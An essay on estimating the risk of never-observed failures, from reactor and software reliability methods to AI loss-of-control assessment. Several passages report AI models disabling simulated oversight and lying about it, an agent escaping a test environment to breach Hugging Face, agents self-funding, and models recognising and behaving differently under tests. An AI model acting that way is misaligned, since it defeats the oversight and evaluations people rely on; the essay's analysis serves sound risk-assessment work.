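# Reasoning about risks from capabilities that have never been observed

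## What makes an unobserved failure hard to estimate

Risk assessment estimates how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be, usually from records of past events, such as insurers' records of fires and airlines' records of engine failures. Engineers have also had to assess disasters for which they had no records. The designers of the first power reactors had to estimate how often a reactor core might melt, and the planners of the first crewed space flights had to estimate the probability of losing the crew. Developers of advanced AI systems now face a similar task. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of human control as one of four risks that they must assess, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

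The usual way to estimate how often something fails is to count failures. If a device faces n independent demands and fails on f of them, its estimated failure probability is f/n. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives this formula for failures on demand in self-driving cars. When nothing has failed yet, the estimate is zero, whether the device has faced ten demands or ten million. Engineers would not act on an estimate of zero, but counting failures gives them no other estimate to use.

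An unobserved failure is hard to estimate partly because of what "probability" means. Frequentists define it as the share of repeated trials in which an event happens, and Bayesians define it as a degree of belief that evidence can change. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that safety engineers use the frequentist definition for component failure rates, which they can measure in large test campaigns, but that this definition is unworkable in practice for rare or unique events. For those events, engineers either apply a failure rate from a familiar setting to a new one or calculate the probability from assumptions about how component failures spread through a system.

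### Exposure, reference classes and Bayes' rule

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as the heat that reactor fuel keeps producing after shutdown. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely a stated event is in a stated period. A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. Exposure is the number of trials, hours or reactor-years in which the failure could have happened, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. If the frequency λ is constant, the probability of at least one event over an exposure t is 1 − e^(−λt).

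Leaving out the exposure can make a risk look trivial. At one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, a single reactor has about a 0.4% chance of melting in forty years. A hundred such reactors accumulate 4,000 reactor-years over the same period, and the chance of at least one melt somewhere is about 33%. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil explains that assessors usually fix the interval at one year for this reason, so that their estimates stay bounded and comparable. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that warns of human extinction from AI.)

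Counting also requires deciding which cases to count. A reference class is the set of past cases that an assessor treats as similar enough to supply a base rate. The same essay puts the failure rate of crewed launches at roughly 1%, whereas NASA's limit for a single mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. A new capsule belongs to the class of crewed launches, but also to those of all orbital launches, maiden flights and vehicles from its manufacturer. Each class has its own failure rate, and the assessor can't determine the right class by arithmetic. Narrowing the class makes its cases more similar to the new system but leaves fewer of them. For a first-of-a-kind system, one whose design has no operating history, the narrowest class is empty.

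Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a starting belief with whatever evidence exists. The belief held before the data is the prior, and the belief after updating on the data is the posterior. Suppose an engineer thinks a new reactor design is equally likely to be sound, with one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years, or flawed, with one per 100. The reactor then runs for fifty years without an accident. A flawed design would get through those years with probability 0.99^50, about 0.605, and a sound one with probability 0.9999^50, about 0.995. Bayes' rule weights each prior by how well that hypothesis predicted the data:

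P(flawed | no accident) = (0.5 × 0.605) / (0.5 × 0.605 + 0.5 × 0.995) ≈ 0.38

Fifty years without an accident have lowered the engineer's probability from 50% to 38%. An accident in the fifty-first year would raise it to about 98%. A colleague who began at 10% would be at about 6% after the same fifty years, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of six, entirely because of their priors. When no accidents have been observed, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and the argument shifts to where the prior came from.

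### An accident, an unused ability and a missing ability

"It has never happened" can describe three quite different situations.

In one kind of case, a known type of accident has not yet happened in a new design. The standard example is a core melt in a new type of reactor. Engineers can study the reactor's drawings, and they have counts of how often its pumps, valves and generators have failed elsewhere. But nobody has seen these failures combine to cause a melt in the new design. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* as the first large-scale attempt to compute the probability of such a combination from the parts. The paper adds that this approach assumes analysts can name the ways of failing in advance. The computed probability leaves out any accident sequence that nobody thought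 of.

A system may also have the ability to do harm but not have done it, such as an AI model that can break into computer networks but has never been used against a hospital. Jackson and colleagues treat such a capability as a source of risk rather than the risk itself, because harm also depends on who uses the model, against what target, and how well the target's owners defend it. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, says that loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Where the ability exists, testers can measure it directly, and the unknowns are propensity and opportunity.

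An uneventful record can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures from hidden ones. MIRI's example of a hidden failure is a flat spare tyre, which thousands of kilometres of uneventful driving would not reveal. Similarly, an hour of an AI system's operation counts as exposure only if the system could have done the harmful thing in that hour. Tests may not count either if the system can tell that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group Apollo Research that Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

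The hardest situation is the one in which the harmful ability does not exist yet. There the exposure is zero as well as the count. Years of safe operation by systems that could not do the thing carry almost no information about a system that could. An assessor then needs two estimates instead of one:

P(harm by a date) = P(the ability exists by then) × P(harm by then, given that the ability exists)

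Two analysts might agree that an ability, if it arrives within the next five years, has a 5% chance of causing harm in that period. If one gives the ability a 10% chance of arriving in that time and the other gives it 80%, their estimates of the overall risk are 0.5% and 4%. The eightfold gap comes entirely from their forecasts of what people will build, and failure statistics don't bear on those forecasts. The chance of harm also depends on when the ability arrives, since arrival at the end of the fourth year leaves only one year of exposure. It depends too on how many copies of the system are running by then, what they can reach and what safeguards exist.

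Assessors can sometimes estimate the risk of something that has never happened. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to MIRI's essay, the physicist Arthur Compton resolved to leave if the chance exceeded three in a million. The physicists had no past cases to go on, but they understood the relevant laws well enough to do the calculation. No comparable theory predicts what a model will be able to do once it is trained, although some measured abilities have followed regular trends. The essay calls predicting capabilities before development "borderline impossible", which is fair as a comment on theory but overstates the difficulty, given those trends.

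AI systems also change faster than nuclear reactors. A reactor keeps roughly the design that its regulator licensed, whereas AI developers release new models within months, and an estimate for one model does not automatically cover the next. The evaluation group METR accordingly limited its judgement in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) to the models that Anthropic had on 15 July.

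The line between an unused ability and a missing one is blurry, because abilities come in degrees. Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that a model already has, and the result can look exactly as if the model lacked it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

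### What dangerous AI autonomy consists of

Dangerous AI autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue goals over long periods without human direction, and against human wishes, well enough to cause severe harm. For a sense of what counts as severe, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by reference to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Because dangerous autonomy is an ability, a system could have it and never hurt anyone. One possible outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

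The ability has four main components. The most basic is working unsupervised for long periods, which involves making plans, carrying them out over many steps and recovering from obstacles.

A system also has to acquire access or resources, such as passwords, money and computing power. *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes Google's 2024 safety framework, whose first level of autonomy is the ability to acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of the system. Researchers call a closely related ability autonomous replication and adaptation. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a system with that ability need not be dangerous, since it might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

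Evading correction covers resisting shutdown, disabling monitors, and behaving well under evaluation while pursuing other aims once deployed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) groups these behaviours with resource acquisition and the loss of human oversight as autonomy and control risks.

Speeding up AI research harms nobody by itself, but it belongs in the list because it changes how soon everything else on the list arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a forecasting group, told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superhuman AI by automating AI research. He put the chance that this automation succeeds by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

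Experts do not agree on how much of each component a system would need. In November 2026, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) still described it as unresolved which combination of behaviours would show a system approaching loss of control, as opposed to isolated failures in particular tests. The estimate also depends on how the components are related. If each of the four had an even chance of reaching a dangerous level within some period, and the four were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be about 6%. If a single advance in training would bring all four at once, the chance would be 50%. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that the assumption is rarely justified.

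By December 2026 people had observed every component in at least partial form, and no catastrophe had followed. Agents were completing long software tasks without help, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found the trend continuing. Some agents had earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, according to the Singapore Consensus. In July an agent powered by OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, with limited disclosed damage (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps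 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a level of measured capability set below the dangerous one to trigger precautions.

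Sightings like these are weaker evidence than they may seem, both for and against a risk. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, covering systems released up to mid-2025. They found none of the eight strongly established, and the two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm, and the systems are now well out of date. But they also observed a limit that will apply to later models. For the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers cannot run the realistic trial that would help settle the question, because a realistic trial of uncontrolled replication would be an instance of it.

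Dangerous AI autonomy therefore spans the situations described above. Several of its components exist and can be measured, but at the end of 2026 the full combination, at a strength that could defeat human countermeasures, could still only be forecast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

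To estimate the risk of a failure that has never been observed, engineers and forecasters apply statistics to failure-free records. They also use probabilistic risk assessment, which computes an accident's frequency from the failure rates of parts and the sequences of failures that would lead to it, and they allow explicitly for mistakes in the calculation itself. Other methods are to analyse precursors (events that would have become accidents if further safeguards had failed), question experts under structured rules, and extrapolate trends.

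## What a record without failures can show

Suppose a system has faced n independent demands and has never failed. If its failure probability on each demand is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes that record unlikely, so the record is evidence against large values, although it can't pick out one small value as correct. The usual convention is to reject any p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains solves

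(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For equipment that runs continuously, the chance of no failure in t hours at a constant rate λ is e^(−λt), and setting that equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t. If a pump has run for 3,000 hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about one failure per 1,000 hours.

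The 95% confidence attached to this bound means that the method, used repeatedly, gives a bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular pump's rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior.

### Three figures from the same record

Engineers often need a single estimate instead of a bound. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any trials, which gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a failure. This amounts to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each, which gives 1/(2(n + 1)). According to the NASA guide *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017), engineers commonly use this formula when there have been no failures. The corresponding estimate of the failure rate over a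 running time t is 0.5/t.

| Method | Formula | n = 25 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/n | 12% | 0.30% |
| Laplace (estimate) | 1/(n + 2) | 3.7% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys (estimate) | 1/(2(n + 1)) | 1.9% | 0.05% |

After 25 trials without a failure, about as many as the Space Shuttle flew before the Challenger disaster, the rule of three gives a figure about six times the Jeffreys estimate. The ratio is about the same after 1,000 trials. Part of this gap exists because the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, while the Jeffreys and Laplace estimates are averages. But Laplace's estimate stays at about twice the Jeffreys estimate however long the record without failures grows, and that difference comes only from their priors.

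Such priors have a large effect on the answer when the data contain no failures, although statisticians call them "noninformative" and intend them to have little effect. Winkler, Smith and Fryback show this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* with the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. The Bayesian 95% bound can lie anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks. Before any data, all of them also give even odds that the agent harms more than half of the patients who receive it, which no radiologist would believe.

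Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. They centre theirs on the old agent's rate of 0.15% and give a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimate is 0.022%. This prior is more sensible, but it also strongly influences the estimate. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the record is weak evidence of improvement. The estimate nonetheless falls to about a seventh of the old rate, because the fitted prior puts most of its probability very close to zero.

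A deliberately pessimistic figure can also lead to an optimistic decision. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive. The rule of three gives a rate of at most 3 in 13,000. At that upper limit, Bayes' rule gives just under a 2% chance that Casey had the disorder, which affects 1 baby in 250,000. The "conservative" rate made her illness look less likely than the estimate by Winkler and colleagues did. They used a prior based on expert advice to estimate the rate at 1 in 14,000, which raises her chance of illness to 5.3%. They recommend keeping the whole posterior distribution and choosing the summary that suits the decision, which in Casey's case was the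 average.

### Borrowing data from similar equipment

A prior can also come from the records of similar equipment. In empirical Bayes, the analyst pools the records of many related components, estimates how much their failure probabilities vary, and uses that spread as the prior for each component. Hierarchical Bayes also puts a prior on the pool's average and spread, so that uncertainty about the pool carries through to the final estimate. In the simplest case, the estimate for one component is a weighted average:

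estimate = Z × (its own failure proportion) + (1 − Z) × (the pool's average), where Z = n/(n + K)

K is the number of trials the pool counts for as evidence. It is large when the pooled components behave alike and small when they differ widely. Suppose a valve has worked in all 25 of its trials, and the pool has an average failure probability of 1% and a K of 100. Then Z is 0.2 and the valve's estimated failure probability is 0.8%, compared with 3.7% under Laplace's rule.

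Quigley, Bedford and Walls, in *Empirical Bayes Estimates of Development Reliability for One Shot Devices*, used this method on a single-use device developed from earlier models. They identified 31 basic failures and arranged them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system's failure back to its parts. For 23 of the 31, they could use records from earlier designs. Such records are most plentiful for the parts that changed least, and the failures that contributed most to the new device's estimated unreliability were ones with little past data, where reviewers had already raised concerns about the redesign.

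An analyst can also abuse the choice of pool by adding components that almost never fail, which lowers every estimate. Quigley and colleagues point out that the formula partly corrects for this, since a more varied pool has a smaller K and so gets less weight. They still consider the method only as trustworthy as the person choosing the pool.

Deciding what belongs in the pool is even harder for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs or two development projects are. Even perfect similarity would not help much when the pool is small. If a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, Laplace's rule gives it an 11/12 chance of succeeding again. The remaining chance of about 8% that the next product falls short is far too high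 for a flight-control system.

### How much testing a very low failure rate requires

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour from a critical system. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, according to the rule of three, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

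Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that, at a required failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour flight, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

Bayesian methods do not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion, and sees t hours without a failure, should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. To arrive at a median time to failure of a billion hours, this observer needs a billion hours of testing without a failure. An engineer who wants a median of a million hours but can run only a thousand hours of tests must already believe, before testing, that the system is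 about that reliable.

Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Testers find the frequent faults first and are left with rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can gain confidence that it hasn't only by running the repaired program for a long time.

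Engineers also can't avoid this problem by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failure is once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. The engineers could then conclude that the versions fail independently and underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

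Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a reassessment of their argument, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has eased the statistical limit. They argue that with longer tests, the main doubts become whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether the checker catches every wrong answer. They also reject the fixed ceilings, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

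### When more clean running lowers confidence

Assessors rarely have enough evidence to justify a complete prior. An assessor might justify 75% confidence that a reactor's shutdown system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, but not the exact shape of the distribution on either side of that figure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement like this one. The assessor considers every prior consistent with the statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the tests.

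Suppose the requirement is at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The least favourable prior puts the 75% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After n clean demands, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is

0.75(1 − 10^−5)^n / [0.75(1 − 10^−5)^n + 0.25(1 − 10^−4)^n]

It rises from 75% to 88% after 10,000 clean demands and to 98% after 30,000.

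That calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this assumption, and found that further tests without failures can eventually lower confidence. A simplified version of their calculation shows why. If the assessor moves one percentage point of the prior to the possibility that the system is unacceptable and its test results all come out alike, so that one success guarantees the rest, confidence peaks at about 97.5% after roughly 50,000 clean demands and falls to 34% by 500,000. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about five times by then, so it has less than a 1% chance of a clean record, whereas a clean record of any length is almost certain if the results all come out alike.

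Test results can be correlated for ordinary reasons. The tests may be easier than real use, or the checker may be missing failures. A very long run without failures is then a reason to inspect the test set-up, because more of the same tests would not show whether it has either problem.

The fall in confidence depends on what else the assessor believes. If the assessor thinks the system might be free of faults, confidence levels off instead of collapsing, because a clean record of any length also fits that possibility. Salako and Zhao think this belief is reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. They also find that a few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against the hypothesis that all the results come out alike.

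How much a record without failures can show depends heavily on whether the tests are independent. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) assume independent tests and find that every further success raises the worst-case probability of future success. They also warn that the least favourable prior for one claim about a system may not be the least favourable for another, so an assessor can't choose one pessimistic prior and use it for every claim.

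### Failures that would leave no one to record them

A record might also be clean because a failure would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of catastrophes that could end humanity, such as large asteroid impacts. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some past period and Q the probability that humanity survives one. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is only about 9%. Most survivors would have no catastrophe in their past and could conclude that catastrophes are rare. If Q is zero, every surviving observer has a clean record, even when P is high.

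In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the claim that our survival biases the record. He argues that observers should count their own survival as evidence of lower risk, because survival is less likely in a dangerous world. If an extinction event has probability p in each century, humanity survives n centuries with probability (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for any other clean record. The disagreement is about whether to take our existence as given before weighing the record. If we do, a clean record is certain whatever p is, so it is no evidence about p.

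Thomas's view is more convincing for a single history. Someone who survives twenty rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder each time, has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though they could never have observed themselves losing. The case is less clear if there are many inhabited planets, because some would survive whatever the risk. Philosophers disagree about what the inhabitants of a surviving planet should infer.

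The dispute has little effect on estimates for AI so far, because AI's record covers only a few years and most of the failures that concern researchers would leave survivors who could report them. A more practical problem is that an agent could disable its monitor, as models have done in laboratory tests. The log would then show no failure even if one had occurred and people were still there to read it.

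### What clean test runs show about an AI model

If an AI model produces no harmful output in 1,000 independent test runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% per run on the rate of harmful output, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model answering a billion queries a day would produce three million harmful answers daily. AI developers can accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft makers can. A million copies of a model running at once would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. It is harder to determine whether those hours are valid evidence of safety.

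Tests without failures count as evidence only if they resemble deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked a language model to reword 309 harmful requests without trying to trick the models being tested, and estimated how often five small models would comply. Rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a clean record on one wording is weak evidence about another. One request about spreading xenophobia had less than a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while a close paraphrase had a 19% chance.

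The model also has to stay the same for the record to apply directly. If a developer retrains it or gives it new tools, the old record becomes evidence about a similar system, and analysts must again decide which systems' records to pool.

Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them is a real-life case of Salako and Zhao's correlated system. If an assessor begins with a 5% probability that a model is like this, no number of clean runs can bring that probability below 5%, because such a model would pass them all. The assessor needs different evidence, such as tests that the model can't distinguish from real use or measurements of its internal activity.

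Testers also undercount failures when they ask each question only once. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it harmfully on another. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the same five models. When each model gave its most likely answer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models, and larger ones may refuse more reliably, but testers can't establish that with one attempt per question.

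### Forecasting rare behaviour at the scale of deployment

A count of failures doesn't show how likely each request was to cause one. Two requests may both get refusals in a test, although one has a 1% chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures in much larger sets of queries than those tested.

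They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They measure p for each query in a small test set, convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that in this range the score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. With 1,000 queries, they fit the line to scores between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, then extend it to predict the score at the top 0.001%, which is about the worst to expect in 100,000 queries.

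The main experiment covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each substance and tested two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

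Even a forecast within a factor of ten can be far off, and some of the errors were much larger. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but they would matter to a developer planning for billions of queries.

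Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to dangerous autonomy. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The predicted worst-case probability of choosing the misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real access to computers.

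The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This will often be false, because attackers change their methods when one fails and users find new uses for a model. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires extrapolating by six.

Later work has improved parts of the method without testing it at that distance. Angell and colleagues criticise the method for relying on one fixed sentence, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They used these estimates on 30% of 7,725 reworded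 requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. That supports the basic idea, but the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and both were random draws from the same collection.

At the lowest probabilities, some estimators run into the original problem again. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 in very small models. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned exactly zero. A method that uses the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best estimator depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse, much as the right summary of Casey's false-positive rate depended on the decision.

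None of these experiments compares a forecast with the failures recorded in a real deployment. They also cover only single answers, whereas an autonomous agent may take thousands of steps, each depending on the ones before. Angell and colleagues describe how their formula could extend to longer exchanges but have not tested the extension. Even if it works, it would estimate only how often a model does something it can already do.

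## Building an estimate from the failure of parts

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines failure records for parts such as pumps, valves and generators to estimate the frequency of an accident that nobody has seen. An analyst who multiplies the probabilities of four or five moderately rare failures can arrive at a frequency thousands of times lower than an accident-free record alone could support.

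Analysts begin by listing initiating events, the disturbances that force a reactor to shut down or threaten its cooling, such as a broken pipe or a failure of the electricity grid. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. For each initiating event, they draw an event tree, which starts from the disturbance and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe state or core damage.

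Each branch needs a probability, but a whole safety system rarely fails often enough for analysts to estimate one from its record. They therefore draw a fault tree for each system, working backwards from its failure to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. If several failures must all occur, the analysts join them with an "and" gate and multiply their probabilities, provided that the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, they use an "or" gate and add the probabilities, which is approximately right when they are small. They continue down the tree until they reach parts for which someone has counted failures, such as a type of valve that sticks once in every thousand times it is needed.

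The frequency of one sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each later failure, given everything that has already gone wrong. Adding up the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel:

core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of initiating event) × P(safeguards fail, given that event)

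### A worked example with two generators

Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.1 times a year, and each of its two backup generators fails with probability 0.05 when needed. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all its power with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10^−4 per year

or once in 4,000 years. The plant's own staff could learn both inputs in a few decades, by counting power cuts and testing the generators every month. That is the appeal of PRA: a few decades of records support an estimate for an event expected once in several thousand years.

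The weak point is the assumption of independence. Two generators may share a fuel supply, a maintenance crew, a manufacturing defect or a basement that floods. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The simplest way to model it is to assume that a fixed fraction of each generator's failures also disables the other. Values near a tenth are common. With a tenth, each generator has a 0.005 probability of a shared failure and a 0.045 probability of a separate one, and the frequency becomes

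0.1 × (0.005 + 0.045²) ≈ 7 × 10^−4 per year

This is nearly three times the first answer, and about 70% of it comes from shared failures. Whether failures are independent also affects what the plant's owner should buy. A third generator cuts the frequency by a factor of twenty if failures are independent, but by little more than a quarter if a tenth of failures disable every generator at once. In that case, the owner might do better to put one of the existing generators on higher ground.

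Losing all power does not melt the core immediately, because batteries can run some equipment for a few hours. If crews fail to restore power in time on one occasion in five, the event tree has three paths:

| After grid power fails | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.099 | Safe |
| Both fail, crews restore power in time | 5.6 × 10^−4 | Safe |
| Both fail, power stays off too long | 1.4 × 10^−4 | Core damage |

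The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal of less than 10^−4 a year for core damage from all causes. In this plant, one sequence alone would exceed that limit. If the generators were independent, the same sequence would have a frequency of 5 × 10^−5 a year, and the plant might meet the goal.

Every input is an estimate, so analysts give each one a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the answer varies. If three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of about seven when the errors are independent. If all three err in the same direction, the product can be wrong by a factor of 27. Inputs from the same source can share the same error. If the failure probability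 for both generators comes from one table, and the table's value is a third of the true value, the estimate for a double failure is a ninth of what it should be.

### From worst cases to probabilities

The first official American study of reactor accidents made little use of probability. The US Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 report, WASH-740, considered a major accident at a large reactor with no containment building, the sealed structure that normally surrounds a reactor. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Its probabilities for such an accident ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor-year, a range so wide that they were little more than guesses. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, recalled that experts of the time did not think anyone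 could estimate this probability.

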